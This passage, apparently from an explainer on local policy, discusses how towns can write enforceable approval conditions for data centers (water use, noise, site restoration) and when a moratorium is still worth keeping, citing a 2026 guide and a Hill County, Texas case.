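Officials may not need long to write rules. *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026) collects ideas from 17 existing guides, including noise limits that account for constant hum, public reporting of water use, and money set aside to restore an abandoned site. Hill County, Texas, replaced its moratorium with a checklist after two weeks, though it was also facing a $100 million lawsuit from a developer.

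A good condition on approval can remove the need to wait. If the town could require the developer to switch to recycled water when supplies run short, and that reduced the possible loss from 15 to nothing, approving the project now would be worth 7. The town would need to be able to enforce the condition. Jackson and Bernard doubt that small fines would deter a company spending billions, and suggest that towns keep the power to cut off water or revoke a site's permission to operate. A pause is most useful when officials don't yet know what condition to write or can't enforce it.
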